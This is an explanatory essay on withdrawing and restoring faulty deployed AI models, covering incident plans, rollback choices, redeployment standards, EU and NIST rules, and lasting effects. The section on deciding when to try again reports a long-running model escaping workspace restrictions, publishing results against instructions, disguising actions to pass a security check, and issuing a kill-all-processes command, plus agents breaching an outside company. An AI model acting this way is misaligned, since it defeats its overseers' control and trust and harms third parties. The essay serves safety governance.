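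Someone must have the authority to act at any hour. In a scenario invented by O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts giving irrelevant answers at 1 a.m., and an automatic limit cuts off most users when too many people mark its answers as unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m., the security team has worked out that something has tampered with users' requests. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down. Without that plan, the leader might reasonably have waited until morning.

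Businesses that use the model need their own plan. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers and safety-critical customers agree on a fallback in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should also allow the developer to withdraw a model without breaking a promise to keep it available. Otherwise, the developer will be under pressure to bring a dangerous version back too soon.

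The team should rehearse by moving a small share of real users back to the old version for a few hours without warning the staff on duty. A rehearsal measures how long the reversal takes and may reveal that a recent software change has broken the old version. A holdback group also helps reveal such failures because its members use the old version every day.

### Confirming the fault and choosing a response

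The team first tries to reproduce the fault. It takes conversations in which people noticed the problem and has both the new and old versions answer the same messages several times, since a single attempt would probably miss a fault that appears in one reply out of ten. If the old version fails just as often, rolling back won't help.

Testing each set of weights with each system prompt can also show where the fault comes from. If the new weights fail with both prompts and the old weights pass with both, the problem is in the new weights. If both sets of weights fail only with the new prompt, the team can restore the old prompt and keep the new weights.

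How long to spend checking an alarm depends on the possible harm. In the earlier example, if an alarm has a 30% chance of being real, each hour of checking lets through an average of 25,000 faulty replies. If the fault is mild flattery, that may be acceptable to avoid an unnecessary rollback. If the model might be encouraging people to stop taking medicine, the team should restrict it first and investigate afterwards.

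| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Tests show that an instruction reduces the fault | The weights keep the tendency, which may return in long conversations |
| Limit a feature | The fault depends on one feature, such as memory | People who used the feature safely lose it too |
| Roll back some users | The fault affects one language, product or group | The team may misjudge who is affected |
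| Roll back everyone | The fault is widespread, or nobody understands it | The old version's faults return |
| Shut the model down | Every available version may have the fault | People who depend on the model lose it |

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for severe responses such as a shutdown. The team can also combine a mild response with a stronger one, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT‑4o's system prompt the night before the full rollback. If a reversal takes one day and the model would otherwise give 1 million faulty replies that day, a prompt change that halves the fault rate from the start prevents 0.5 million of them.

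Exempting important customers from an automatic limit makes sense when the danger comes from other people misusing the model, but not when the model's own answers are unreliable. In the 1 a.m. scenario, the limit exempts a small group of essential users, who continue to receive irrelevant answers about 15% of the time. These may be the customers whom a wrong answer would harm most.

### Is the earlier version better?

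The old version also has faults, which may be why the developer replaced it, so the team should compare the harm each version would do. This example gives each fault a weight, with one flattering reply counting as 1.

| Fault | New version, per million replies | Old version, per million replies | Weight of each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a dangerous medical decision | 20 | 2 | w |
| Flatters the user | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
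| Contains a factual error | 30,000 | 35,000 | 3 |

The new version's total is 20w + 110,000 and the old version's is 2w + 115,000, so the totals are equal when w is about 280. Rolling back is therefore better if supporting one dangerous medical decision is worse than about 280 flattering replies, and most people would accept that it is. But if the team looked only at the two common faults, it would keep the new version.

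The weights are a matter of judgement, and people will disagree about them. Calculating the break-even point at least shows which disagreements affect the decision. In this example, the decision is the same whether w is 1,000 or 10,000.

The old version's scores may also be out of date, so the team should retest it before launch with the latest tests and the red team's newest successful attacks. The old version may have the same fault, particularly if both versions came from the same base model. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario, the company refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked that model for the same dangerous behaviour. A developer in that position needs a different fallback, such as a version from before the suspect training or a service with fewer features.

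### Moving users back

The order in which users are moved can matter as much as the speed. Suppose one product accounts for a tenth of the users and half of the faulty replies. Moving everyone in random order over a day produces 1 million faulty replies. Moving that product's users first reduces that to 600,000. If no group is clearly at greater risk, a random order is simpler and lets the team compare the two versions during the rollback.

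Some traffic may still reach the faulty version after the team rolls back the main service, because businesses often request a specific version by name and a partner may run its own copy. The team needs a list of every place that serves the model, and should check after the rollback that requests for the faulty version have stopped.

To verify the rollback, the team repeats the test that revealed the fault on the live service. The team should test both new conversations and ones that began under the faulty version, where old replies and memories could bring the behaviour back. User ratings are a poor check on a rollback meant to remove flattery, because approval may fall when the flattery stops and make a successful rollback look like a mistake.

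O'Brien and colleagues advise contacting safety-critical customers first, then other businesses and individual subscribers. The notice should give the dates and describe the fault plainly enough for people to tell whether it affected them. Someone who made a medical decision on the model's advice needs to know that the advice was unreliable, which they wouldn't learn from an announcement that the company has improved the model's personality.

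After the rollback, the team can look for the cause without rushing to stop harm to users. This requires the faulty model's weights, logs and reward versions, so nobody should delete them during the rollback. O'Brien and colleagues also want the review to explain why the earlier checks missed the fault, because if a developer fixes only the model, the same checks may miss a fault in the next one.

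### Deciding when to try again

OpenAI had to make this decision in 2026 about a model that can work unsupervised for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how the company first gave a limited number of staff monitored access to the model. The model got around restrictions on its working environment and published some results outside the company, although it had been told to share them only internally. In another task, it disguised what it was doing to get past a security check.

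OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured this behaviour. Earlier models usually stopped when they met such a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way past it. Its individual actions could also look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
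- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect and control long sessions.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. When it published the account several weeks later, it had not seen any serious attempt to get around the safeguards succeed.

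Replaying real failures is a sensible test, but this one leaves much uncertainty. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or how many misaligned actions the safeguards caught. If it replayed 20 and the monitor missed nothing serious, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 14%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model didn't always misbehave again, and a replay in which it behaves well doesn't test the monitor. If the model misbehaved in only 10 of the 20, the upper bound rises to 26%.

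The severity ratings are debatable too. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. It did no damage because it timed out. A developer should rate such an action by the damage it could have done, since a similar command may not time out.

Critics objected that OpenAI had resumed without a formal standard for resuming. Developers have written many thresholds that require them to stop or add safeguards, but very few conditions that they must meet before they can resume. Official guidance and the research literature have the same gap. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high standard for models that could cause a catastrophe, but they list the requirements for redeployment as an open question. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company investigates incidents and corrects their causes, but sets no test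 that a withdrawn model must pass before it returns.

The critics also pointed out that the new safeguards protect people only where they are switched on. A day after this account, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation that it had deliberately run without its deployment safeguards. A standard for resuming should therefore state which uses of the model it covers.

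A developer can't write an exact pass mark in advance for repairing a fault that nobody has imagined, but it can set one after finding the fault and before testing the repair. It can also decide in advance who will judge the result, preferably someone who didn't build the repair.

The limit for returning a model to service should be stricter than the limit for withdrawing it, or small random changes in the measured fault rate could cause repeated withdrawals and returns. In the grading example, the developer withdraws the model at a measured fault rate of 1.2%. It might allow the repaired version back only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 0.6%. If the repaired version's true rate is 0.3%, the developer would need to grade about 2,600 replies for the version to have an 80% chance of passing. The repaired version should also pass the ordinary release tests and start with a small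 share of users, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

### What the EU and NIST ask for

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. It covers systemic risks, which are severe, large-scale dangers. If a signatory no longer considers these risks acceptable, or can foresee that they soon won't be, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It must then add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding.

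This comes close to requiring a standard for resuming, but signatories largely define for themselves what counts as acceptable. They must still justify their criteria and include a safety margin. They must also tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case for the model. A developer could use those conditions as rollback triggers.

The code also sets deadlines for a first report after a developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident.

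| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's physical or mental health | 15 days |

The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident and must include an analysis of the root cause. These reporting deadlines are far too long for a rollback. In the earlier example, the model would produce 30 million faulty replies in 15 days. Ordinary flattery probably falls outside the code unless it seriously harms someone, so developers need their own rules for most faults caused by human feedback.

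Developers don't have to sign the code and can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. But under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission may ask any provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where necessary (European Commission, *Article 93*). The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

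The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers more practical advice in *Manage*, part of its guide to handling AI risks. It recommends backup systems, thresholds for switching a system off and clear responsibility for doing so. It also advises organisations to preserve evidence, look for the root cause and set their own criteria for redeployment. NIST describes the guide's suggestions as voluntary and is revising the framework behind it.

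### What a rollback cannot undo

Rolling back a model stops new faulty replies but doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones. People may already have left a job, sent an angry message or stopped a treatment on the model's advice. Information the model has published may also spread before anyone removes it. When OpenAI's long-running model published its results outside the company, staff quickly took them down, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in the same public competition cited it. That method was useful, but a dangerous one would have been just as hard to take back.

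A developer can't take back weights once it has published them. O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models that the developer serves itself, because restrictions on downloaded models are largely unenforceable. Microsoft researchers withdrew their open model WizardLM‑2 in April 2024, soon after releasing it, because they had skipped a required toxicity test. By then, others had copied the weights and could keep sharing them. A developer can publish a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one, but it can't make people stop using their copies. It should therefore serve a new model itself for a while before publishing the weights, as the EU code also suggests.

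Faulty replies can also end up in training data. In the earlier example, the new version writes 350 million replies before the rollback is complete, and 7 million of them are faulty. If the developer randomly picks 100,000 of the 350 million as training examples, about 2,000 will be faulty. If the fault is flattery and the developer favours highly rated replies, the number will probably be higher, because users tend to rate flattery highly. This also makes users' ratings from those days suspect. The safest course is to set aside all replies and ratings from the faulty version until someone has reviewed them.

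A successor model may have started training on this data before anyone noticed the fault, as happened with OpenAI's goblin problem. The developer therefore needs a record of the data and starting weights used for each model, so that it can find the affected models within hours and decide whether to restart their training, repair them or test them more heavily. Without this record, the fault may return months later in a model that nobody connects with the rollback.

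Users may also miss the withdrawn version. In their generative AI companion to NIST's framework, Autio, Schwartz and colleagues tell organisations to consider users' "emotional entanglement" when they retire a system (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GV-1.7-002*). When OpenAI launched GPT‑5 in August 2025, it removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to the older model, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

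A rollback could meet the same resistance as OpenAI's replacement of GPT‑4o with a newer model, even though that change did not reverse a faulty update. It would be especially hard if people enjoyed the fault, since those most attached to a flattering model may also be the ones it harms most. If the danger isn't urgent, the developer can give notice and let people save their conversations. If it is urgent, the developer has to withdraw the version anyway, explain why, and have people ready to help users distressed by the change.
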